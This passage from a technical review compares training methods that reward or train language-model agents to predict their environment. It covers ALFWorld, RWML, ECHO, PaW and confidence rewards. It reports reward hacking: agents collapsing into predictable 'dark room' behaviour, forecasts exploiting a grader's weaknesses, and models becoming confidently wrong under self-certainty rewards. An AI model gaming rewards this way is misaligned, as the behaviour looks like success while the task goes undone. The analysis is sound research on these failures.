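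An agent that learns to predict something relevant may still be unable to use it. In another run without the division, Wang rewarded the agent for predicting a feature of the hidden state that it couldn't observe directly. The agent later answered 99% of questions about that feature correctly, compared with 83% for always giving the more common answer, but it completed only 24.3% of its tasks.

### Predicting events the agent has already caused

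Yu and colleagues had a clear success with a prediction reward, in ALFWorld and with GRPO's usual division. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes their method, RWML, which trains a model to predict before it trains the same model to act:

1. The model attempts each training task several times, without any reward. The code saves every step as a history, an action and the observation that followed.
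2. A separate predictor identifies steps that are easy to predict. The code keeps only a tenth of these.
3. The model reads a saved history and action, reasons about them and writes down the observation it expects.
4. An embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, compares the forecast with the real observation. The reward is 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise.
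5. After this stage, the model trains on its tasks with a reward for success only.

The second test environment was τ²-Bench, where the model acts as a customer-service agent and looks things up while talking to a simulated customer. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs. Yu and colleagues used a 7B model for ALFWorld and an 8B model for τ²-Bench.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
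|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction only | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The model improved at its tasks before it received any reward for completing them. Learning the right format does not fully explain this improvement. In a control run with the same data, Yu and colleagues rewarded only correct formatting, and the model reached 15.1% in ALFWorld and 32.2% in τ²-Bench.

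Wang notes that RWML rewards the quality of each forecast, not the change in accuracy between steps, and that the published results don't show whether differences within groups persist. On this view, the criterion is consistent with RWML's success but doesn't explain it.

Taken literally, the criterion even seems to count against RWML. The prediction reward is the only reward in this stage, so it accounts for all the differences within every group, and the model can control its score by changing its forecasts. But every attempt in a group concerns the same saved step, so the model can't change what it has to predict, and standing in front of a shelf won't make that step easier. Because RWML fixes how predictable the event is, the model can earn more only by reducing its error. This suggests that control over the events themselves is the dangerous kind, though neither study tests that distinction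 directly.

RWML failed when its saved steps were poor. On average, 43.2% of the 7B model's commands in ALFWorld were invalid. When Yu and colleagues didn't filter out easy steps, the model's success rate after the prediction stage was only 2.9%, well below the untrained model's. They blame the invalid commands, which could come to dominate the reward. The filter made little difference when they used scripted play with no invalid commands. Invalid commands presumably tend to draw the same uninformative reply, so the unfiltered data contained many trivial predictions. This resembles the dark-room problem, except that the model had no part in choosing the predictable situation.

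The scoring method mattered too. Success in ALFWorld after the prediction stage was 3.6% when another language model graded the forecasts on a scale from 0 to 1, and 14.5% when it marked them right or wrong. The grader sometimes rewarded forecasts that exploited its weaknesses.

Yu and colleagues warn that token-level prediction, which requires the exact wording of the next observation, "can lead to model collapse". The warning concerns ordinary supervised training on the text of observations, where the model earns no reward and chooses no actions. A model trained that way completed 2.8% of the ALFWorld chores, which is a serious failure but isn't evidence that agents seek out predictable places. The warning therefore doesn't support Wang's reading of it as an early hint of the dark-room failure.

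### Other agents that forecast, and agents that collapse without forecasting

*VAGEN* (2025) describes a training framework for models that work with images as well as text. Before choosing an action, the model can describe the current state, reason about how its action will change it, or both. Wang counts VAGEN as a success for rewarding this kind of reasoning. VAGEN is closer to Wang's own experiments than RWML is, because the agent reasons about the future while acting and could therefore steer towards situations that are easy to describe.

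VAGEN also computes advantages differently from standard GRPO, but Wang could not tell from its description whether it still divides by the group's standard deviation. This matters because GiGPO also redesigned the comparison but kept the division, and it collapsed. Without knowing whether VAGEN kept the division, we can only say that its success doesn't contradict the criterion.

Wang groups information gain-based policy optimization, a 2025 method for agents that act over many turns, with rewards for change rather than level. A true information-gain reward would give an agent no reason to stay in a dark room, but the gains could still differ between failed attempts, and the division would magnify those differences. Wang cites the method but does not measure how its reward varies, so the criterion does not settle this case either.

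*RAGEN* (2025) reports a similar-looking collapse that happened without a prediction reward. It trained language-model agents on several tasks, including a simple gambling game (Bandit) and a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban). In both, the agents improved at first but later collapsed into what *RAGEN* calls the Echo Trap, repeating memorised reasoning while their output became less varied.

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) adds that differences in reward and the entropy of the policy fall sharply in the Echo Trap. It attributes the problem to rare success-or-failure rewards, which are the same whether success came from good reasoning or luck, and so may reinforce whatever happened to work.

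The variance criterion doesn't explain this, because the agents had no extra reward whose differences could dominate training. PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, only delayed the collapse in Bandit and Sokoban, whereas Wang's PPO agent never collapsed. In Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO. The Echo Trap therefore seems to have a different cause. An early rise followed by repetitive behaviour doesn't show that an agent is seeking predictability. A developer would also need to check whether the agent has a prediction reward and whether its forecasts have become almost perfect.

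### Rewarding models for being confident

Some researchers have tried to train reasoning models without telling them whether their answers are correct, by rewarding confidence instead. Zhao, Kang and colleagues proposed one such reward, self-certainty, in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared it with two similar rewards. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. If π is this set of probabilities and U gives every token the same probability, the three rewards are averages over an answer of the following quantities:

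self-certainty: KL(U ‖ π)

token-level entropy reward: −H(π)

trajectory-level entropy reward: ln π(the token the model wrote)

All three are high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, and none of their formulas uses the correct answer. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if each token has a probability of 0.25, 0.43 if one token has 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each.

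This can still improve a model. Suppose it solves one problem in 60% of its attempts and another in 30%, but on the second problem it gives the same wrong answer half the time. Its average is 45%. Training it to always give its most common answer would raise the average to 50%, because it would solve the first problem every time and the second never. If there were two problems like the second for every one like the first, the average would instead fall from 40% to 33%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says more generally that confidence is a useful reward only if it goes together with being right. It describes the gains in mathematics and coding as drawing out abilities the model already had.

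Zhang and colleagues trained several models on 7,500 maths problems using GRPO. The table shows what percentage of another 500 problems each model solved as it trained on self-certainty.

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
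| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Two of the three general models improved and then fell below their starting scores, and the third got worse from the start. The model already trained heavily on mathematics kept improving, which fits the idea that confidence helps when a model's initial answers are good.

Not every score declined. With the token-level entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1% to 79.8% by step 60 and was still 78.8% at step 80. But on harder problems from the 2025 AIME, its score rose from 50.0% to 61.5% by step 20 and then fell to 30.8%. Training Qwen2.5-3B with the trajectory-level reward broke down completely before step 20.

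Much of the early gain came from presentation. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B found the right answer to 291 of the 500 problems but gave only 260 of them in the required format. After 20 steps it gave 288 right answers in that format, although its total number of right answers had slipped to 289. By step 40 the total was down to 261. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives 235, but this appears to be the number of wrong answers, as their breakdown adds up to 261 right ones.)

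The models also used words such as "but", "wait" and "because" less often. These words often mark a change of direction or a further step in the reasoning. At first this helped, because models that had kept doubting a correct answer until they reached the length limit now finished. Later, the models settled too quickly on wrong answers.

Work from 2026 suggests that careful tuning only delays the decline. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five rewards that need no answer key, each with its own tuned settings, on a 1.7B model. It concludes that such rewards eventually fail whatever the settings, though in different ways:

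- Self-certainty and majority voting, which rewards the most common answer among several attempts, declined most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the training data.
- A reward for the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- The two entropy rewards led to repetition, since a model can lower its average entropy by writing the same likely tokens again and again.

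*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives a reason why the outcome can be worse than in the example with two problems, where training only makes each problem's most common answer more common. A model uses the same parameters for all its problems, so a change that shifts every answer in the same direction, such as a preference for one number, can earn reward on every problem at once. In the extreme, the model collapses to giving the same answer to everything. In the experiments, removing this shared influence prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

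The collapse was also worse for models with high initial entropy. Zhang and colleagues had found that such models gained the most from confidence rewards early in training, so early gains may be a poor predictor of later performance.

### How close is this to a dark room?

The trajectory-level reward is the log score applied to the model's own writing. The model picks each token from its own probabilities, so those are the true probabilities and its forecast has no error to reduce. Apart from the adjustment for length, the average reward is minus the entropy of what the model writes, so the model can raise it only by becoming more predictable.

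Wang's agents had something to learn about the kitchen before their rewards came to depend mainly on predictability. When a model is rewarded for confidence, its rewards depend mainly on predictability from the first training step. A model that keeps repeating the same tokens has also found something very like a dark room, because its output is easy to predict and useless for the task.

The cause of the collapse is different, though. Wang's agents had a reward for completing chores, but dividing by the standard deviation let a tiny prediction reward overwhelm it. The models trained only on confidence had no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues divided by the standard deviation in all their experiments, so they can't show whether it made the decline faster, but removing that step would not give a model any information about which answers are right.

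These rewards also behave differently from the stated confidence that did little harm in Wang's test. An agent that states its confidence on a fixed scale soon gives every attempt the highest rating, so the attempts no longer differ in reward. Because self-certainty has no maximum, attempts can keep differing in reward long after the model is practically certain. In the four-token example, raising the most likely token's probability from 0.97 to 0.9997 raises self-certainty from 2.08 to 5.52, although the model's choice hardly changes.

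A model rewarded only for confidence can also earn a high reward for being certain of something false, because nothing checks its answers. In a dark-room failure, the predictions are still accurate. A collapsed agent in ALFWorld correctly forecasts that the shelf will look the same, because the simulation checks every forecast.

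## Does prediction work better as a training loss than as a reward?

Designers can also train an agent to predict by using an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that updates the network directly instead of through the reward. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.1 to finding a mug in a cupboard, opens the cupboard and finds one. Its surprise is 2.30, whereas it would be 0.01 at a familiar shelf where the agent gives what it sees a probability of 0.99. An accuracy reward therefore makes the agent less likely to open cupboards. An auxiliary loss adjusts the network to give the mug a higher probability next time, without penalizing the choice to open the cupboard.

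### The incentive that a loss leaves out

Let θ be the network's parameters, τ an episode, π(τ) the probability that the agent produces that episode, and ℓ(τ) the network's total surprise at the observations in it. Changing θ changes both the agent's predictions and the episodes it produces, so the slope of the average surprise has two terms:

∇E[ℓ(τ)] = E[∇ℓ(τ)] + E[ℓ(τ) ∇ln π(τ)]

Training on the ∇ℓ(τ) term makes the recorded observations more probable. Training on the ∇ln π(τ) term makes surprising episodes rarer, which can lead the agent to a dark room. An auxiliary loss uses only the ∇ℓ(τ) term, because the code treats the recorded episode as fixed. A reward for low surprise uses only the ∇ln π(τ) term. (Wang's agents wrote their forecasts as part of their output, so the reward could also teach them to write better ones.)

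The network also learns most from the loss where it predicts badly. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the surprise averaged over the words of the observation. It pushes up the network's score for each correct word with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that word. The strength is 0.9 for the mug and 0.01 for the shelf, so an agent that stays at the shelf gets no reward and learns almost nothing.

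*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent that learned from images and had three extra tasks. It learned how to change the pixels in each part of the image as much as possible, predicted its next reward from the three preceding frames, and got extra practice at estimating future reward. Its training added a separately weighted loss for each task to the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the extra tasks don't directly affect the policy. They shape the features the policy relies on, which can change what the agent does.

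### Learning from what the terminal prints

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, applied an auxiliary loss to language models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. With their 8B model, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded. GRPO learns little from the rest, although every failed attempt contains error messages and file listings that show how the terminal responds. Their method works as follows:

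1. The agent attempts each task 16 times, with up to 16 turns per attempt. Automatic tests decide whether an attempt earns 1 or 0.
2. One pass through the network gives the probability of every token in the transcript.
3. The code applies the GRPO loss to the agent's own tokens and cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.05, to the tokens that the terminal printed.
4. Both losses update the same network.

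The method needs no extra attempts or second pass. Shrivastava and colleagues excluded the standard warnings about badly formatted commands because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 100 held-out tasks like those in training and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
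|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on expert demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

Each agent attempted the 89 tasks in TerminalBench-2.0 five times, for a total of 445 attempts. The doubling at 8B is a rise from 12 successes to 23, and the doubling at 14B is a rise from 23 to 48. The model trained on demonstrations gained one more success. The gains on the held-out tasks are more consistent. The plain 8B model with ECHO also matched, on those tasks, the model that had learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations and then trained with GRPO alone.

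The agents learned to predict terminal output. Shrivastava and colleagues tested them on 2,168 transcripts from a stronger model. ECHO lowered the 8B model's average surprise per token from 0.29 to 0.07 on familiar kinds of task and from 0.46 to 0.32 on one unfamiliar set, while GRPO alone barely changed it. But better prediction may not be why the agents improved at their tasks. Training an agent on the wrong output would test whether it is, and none of the main comparisons does this.

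### Does an indirect incentive remain?

Predictions and actions come from the same network, so the loss can still change what the agent does. Shrivastava and colleagues showed this by switching off the task reward and continuing to train their best 8B agent on the prediction loss alone. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 points on another unfamiliar set, but fell by 3.9 on a third. (These are the best scores reached during the extra training, and the code kept only attempts in which every command was valid.)

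The effect can also be harmful. Raising the weight of the loss from 0.05 to 0.2 could make training collapse into useless behaviour whose output was easy to predict. This looks very much like a dark room, although the loss doesn't reward the agent for choosing easy observations. One explanation is that a heavily weighted loss damages the policy, and a damaged policy tends to repeat itself. The predictable output would then be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The loss wouldn't help the agent leave either, because a network that already predicts the output has almost nothing left to learn from it.

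Developers can also bring the incentive back by accident. If they train several agents and keep the one with the lowest prediction loss, they favour agents whose observations happened to be easy to predict. Population-based training had this effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Selecting agents by task success instead would avoid this problem.

### Keeping noise out of the loss

In *ECHO*, the agent trains on nearly everything the terminal prints. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, argue that much of what an agent observes isn't worth predicting. In an online shop, for example, search results are full of product codes that nobody could guess. Their method, PaW, also adds a prediction loss to ordinary reinforcement learning, but makes three changes:

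- The agent trains only on observations that followed the 75% of its actions with the highest entropy, on the theory that these teach it most.
- The loss for each token is 1 − p instead of −ln p, and the code ignores any token that the model already gives a probability above 0.2.
- The weight of the loss is 1 minus the group's average reward as a fraction of the maximum. It is 1 when every attempt earns nothing and falls towards 0 as the agent masters the task.

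If p is a token's probability, the push on that token has strength p(1 − p) with the new loss and 1 − p with cross-entropy. For a product code with a probability of 0.001, the new loss reduces the strength from 0.999 to about 0.001. For a word with a probability of 0.2, the strength falls only from 0.8 to 0.16. Noise takes up much of the training with cross-entropy, similar to the way a noisy TV holds a curious agent in place.

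Lu and colleagues tested PaW in ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with a search engine, averaging three runs for each result. With a 1.5B model, PaW raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop. When they used cross-entropy as the prediction loss instead, the rates were 68.5% and 57.2%, lower than with no prediction loss. With a 7B model, the gains were 3 and 4 points, which could be due to chance given how much the runs varied.

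PaW produced its largest gain with a 3B Llama model on WebShop. Trained with GRPO alone, the model succeeded in 4.0% of episodes, because it rarely earned any reward to learn from. Adding PaW raised its success rate to 62.2% and increased training time by about 2%.

### Training on nonsense

If these gains come from learning how the environment works, they should disappear when the prediction targets are wrong. Wang tested this on the 4B model in ALFWorld. The agents still wrote a short forecast at each step, but earned no reward for it. Instead, a cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.1 trained the network to produce the correct forecast. GRPO still divided by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the share of the 140 chores that each agent completed, with one run per row and the same random seed throughout.

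| Extra training | Chores completed | What remains of the true targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | – |
| Second round of training on the same attempts | 48.6% | Nothing |
| Correct forecasts | 68.6% | Everything |
| Correct forecasts shuffled between situations | 81.4% | Format and household vocabulary |
| Random words from outside ALFWorld, in the forecast format | 87.1% | Format |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | Nothing except text to learn |

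The second round of training shows that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The shuffled forecasts show that the agent can improve without learning which observation follows which action. This control is slightly imperfect, because about a tenth of the swapped forecasts came from attempts at the same chore, which start in the same situation, and all the swapped forecasts described household objects. Using random words from outside ALFWorld removes both problems, and the agent did even better with them. When the format was removed as well, the agent did about as well as the one that learned correct forecasts.

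Wang also tried replacing the training signal with random noise of a similar structure. That agent scored 43.2% in the small tests during training, compared with 49.5% for its baseline, so just disturbing the network doesn't help. The network has to learn to produce text, though apparently any text works. Wang concludes that the extra loss acts as a regulariser, meaning it stops the network from fitting its training signal too narrowly. The experiments don't show how it does this.

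The results vary a lot with the random seed, so these runs don't show that nonsense is better than the truth. The next table gives each seed's average over the last six small tests.

| Seed | No extra loss | Correct forecasts | Shuffled forecasts | Random words in the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 69.3% | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| 42 | 39.1% | 63.5% | 60.4% | 77.6% |
| 96 | 51.6% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 60.9% |

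With the third seed, neither correct nor shuffled forecasts gave any gain. Over the three seeds, the agent completed an average of 59.5% of the 140 chores with correct forecasts, compared with 44.1% without the loss. But the agent that had neither a prediction signal nor GRPO's division completed 57.9%. Removing the division might therefore help as much as adding the loss. Wang hasn't tested the two changes together.

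Part of the gain may also come from the prompt, because the agents with the extra loss had to write forecasts before acting and the baseline agents did not. At 8B, an agent with this prompt and no extra loss completed 52.1% of the chores, compared with 45.0% for the baseline. That difference could be due to chance, and no run tested the prompt alone at 4B.

The gain also didn't carry over reliably to other environments. In the small version of WebShop, agents trained on correct forecasts scored 63.0% with one seed and 46.0% with another, compared with 60.0% without the loss. In HiddenRule-Gym, the loss made no clear difference.

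The first version of Wang's preprint credited the auxiliary loss with a gain of about 20 points and recommended it to developers. Shuffled forecasts had already done as well as correct ones, but Wang noted that the shuffling was leaky and that the random-word test was still running, and promised to rewrite the claim if random words gave the same gain. They did, and the revised version advises developers not to spend resources on correct targets.

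### A different kind of collapse at 8B

All ten of Wang's 4B runs with an auxiliary loss in ALFWorld stayed healthy. With the 8B model, two of the three runs on correct forecasts ended with no successes:

- With seed 0, success fell to zero by about step 20 and never recovered. The agent's output shrank from 179 tokens per step to 36.
- With seed 42, the agent also failed every test between steps 20 and 30, but then recovered and completed 85.0% of the 140 chores.
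- With the third seed, the agent reached 71.9% in a small test before falling to zero at about step 85.

An 8B agent trained on shuffled forecasts completed 79.3% of the chores. With seed 0, the agent that had collapsed scored 65.1% in the small tests after Wang halved the loss weight.

The explanation for the reward collapses doesn't apply here. These agents had no prediction reward for the division to magnify, and the weight of a loss doesn't pass through the division, so it can't cancel out. This fits the seed 0 result, where halving the weight prevented the collapse, whereas cutting the prediction reward to a tenth had made no difference. The behaviour also differed. After the reward collapses, the entropy of the agents' output rose again and every episode ran to full length, but in the seed 0 run entropy fell to 0.03 and episodes did not lengthen in the same way.

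Wang suggests that the prediction loss dominates training while the agent rarely succeeds, because the task reward then gives the network little to learn from. This could explain seed 0, but not the third seed, where the agent was doing most of its chores when the decline began. Another possibility, which no experiment tests, is that the network can become almost certain of correct forecasts because they are learnable, and that this certainty spreads to its choice of actions. With shuffled forecasts, the network never becomes so certain.

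It isn't clear that correct targets caused the collapses. If one agent in three avoids collapse under full-weight training on correct forecasts, and the shuffled and half-weight runs carried the same risk, both of those runs would avoid it by chance about 11% of the time. Shrivastava and colleagues trained 8B and 14B models on real terminal output and reported no such collapses at their chosen weight of 0.05. Wang's half weight was also 0.05, though the two losses cover different text and aren't strictly comparable.

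### Does learning about the world explain the gains?

Wang argues that gains credited to world modelling (learning to predict how an environment responds) may come largely from the extra update itself. Lu and colleagues ran similar controls with the 1.5B model and got the opposite result.

| Prediction targets | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| True observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
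| Shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The random-token result is weaker evidence than it looks. Under PaW's loss, a token with a probability of 0.00001 gets a push of only 0.00001, so random targets barely train the network, and the agent would score close to the baseline whether Wang is right or wrong. The shuffled observations are a better test because ordinary household text contains words that a model can partly guess. Agents trained on true observations scored 5.7 points higher in ALFWorld and 7.4 points higher in WebShop than agents trained on shuffled ones. But a mismatched word usually gets a smaller push because it is less probable than the true one, so the agents with shuffled targets probably received less extra training.

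The two studies also differ in other ways, so each result could be right for its own set-up. Lu and colleagues used 128 attempts per training step, compared with Wang's 32, and their agents predicted whole observations instead of a few features. Their baseline was also much stronger, which may leave less room for a regulariser to help.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide some support for Wang from a related method in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained a 7B model to predict saved steps, as Yu and colleagues did in RWML, without any task reward. When the agent could see a list of valid commands, its success in ALFWorld rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. It still rose to 34.6% when the targets were observations from unrelated steps, although the model had become much worse at predicting, and to 30.4% when a coin flip decided the rewards. Without the list of commands,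 training on true observations gave the lowest success of the three, at 9.0% against more than 14% for each of the others.

Much of the improvement in these experiments had little to do with foresight. With the list, the untrained model failed to carry out a command on 63% of steps, and training with any of the three kinds of reward brought this below 20%. The trained agents also got stuck in loops less often. But Che and colleagues studied prediction as a separate stage of training, not as a loss alongside a task reward, so their results don't settle the question for *ECHO* or PaW.

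Shrivastava and colleagues could reply that terminal output is much richer than Wang's forecasts, which cover only three simple features. An agent may gain much more from predicting which error a command will cause than from predicting whether a drawer will be open. They could also point out that prediction training alone helped on tasks where the output shows what went wrong, as Python errors do, and hurt on a set where it shows less. That pattern would be surprising if any text worked equally well. The evidence is still indirect, because they chose this explanation after seeing the results.

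A fair test would change only the prediction targets. The agent would still read the real terminal output while it worked, and would then be trained on a separate copy of each transcript. The copy would contain the true output in one version, output from an unrelated task in another, and random words matching the true output's total length in a third. A control with no prediction targets would use the same amount of computation for a second round of ordinary training. Training on a separate copy requires a second pass through the network, so the version with true output would need that pass too.

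A fair comparison would need updates of similar size as well as equal computation. Random words stay hard to predict, so under cross-entropy they keep producing large updates long after the true output has become easy to predict. Under PaW's loss they produce almost none. Researchers would need to adjust the loss weights until the updates were similar in size, then repeat each version with several seeds. If the agents trained on true output did clearly better, the improvement would be due to learning about the environment. If the agents trained on unrelated output did just as well while still predicting terminal output badly, Wang's explanation would hold for *ECHO* too.

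*Model What Matters* (2026) describes agents that train only on selected parts of each observation. Code selects these parts based on how the agent responded next. If content matters, they should teach the agent more than an equal amount of text picked at random from the same observations.
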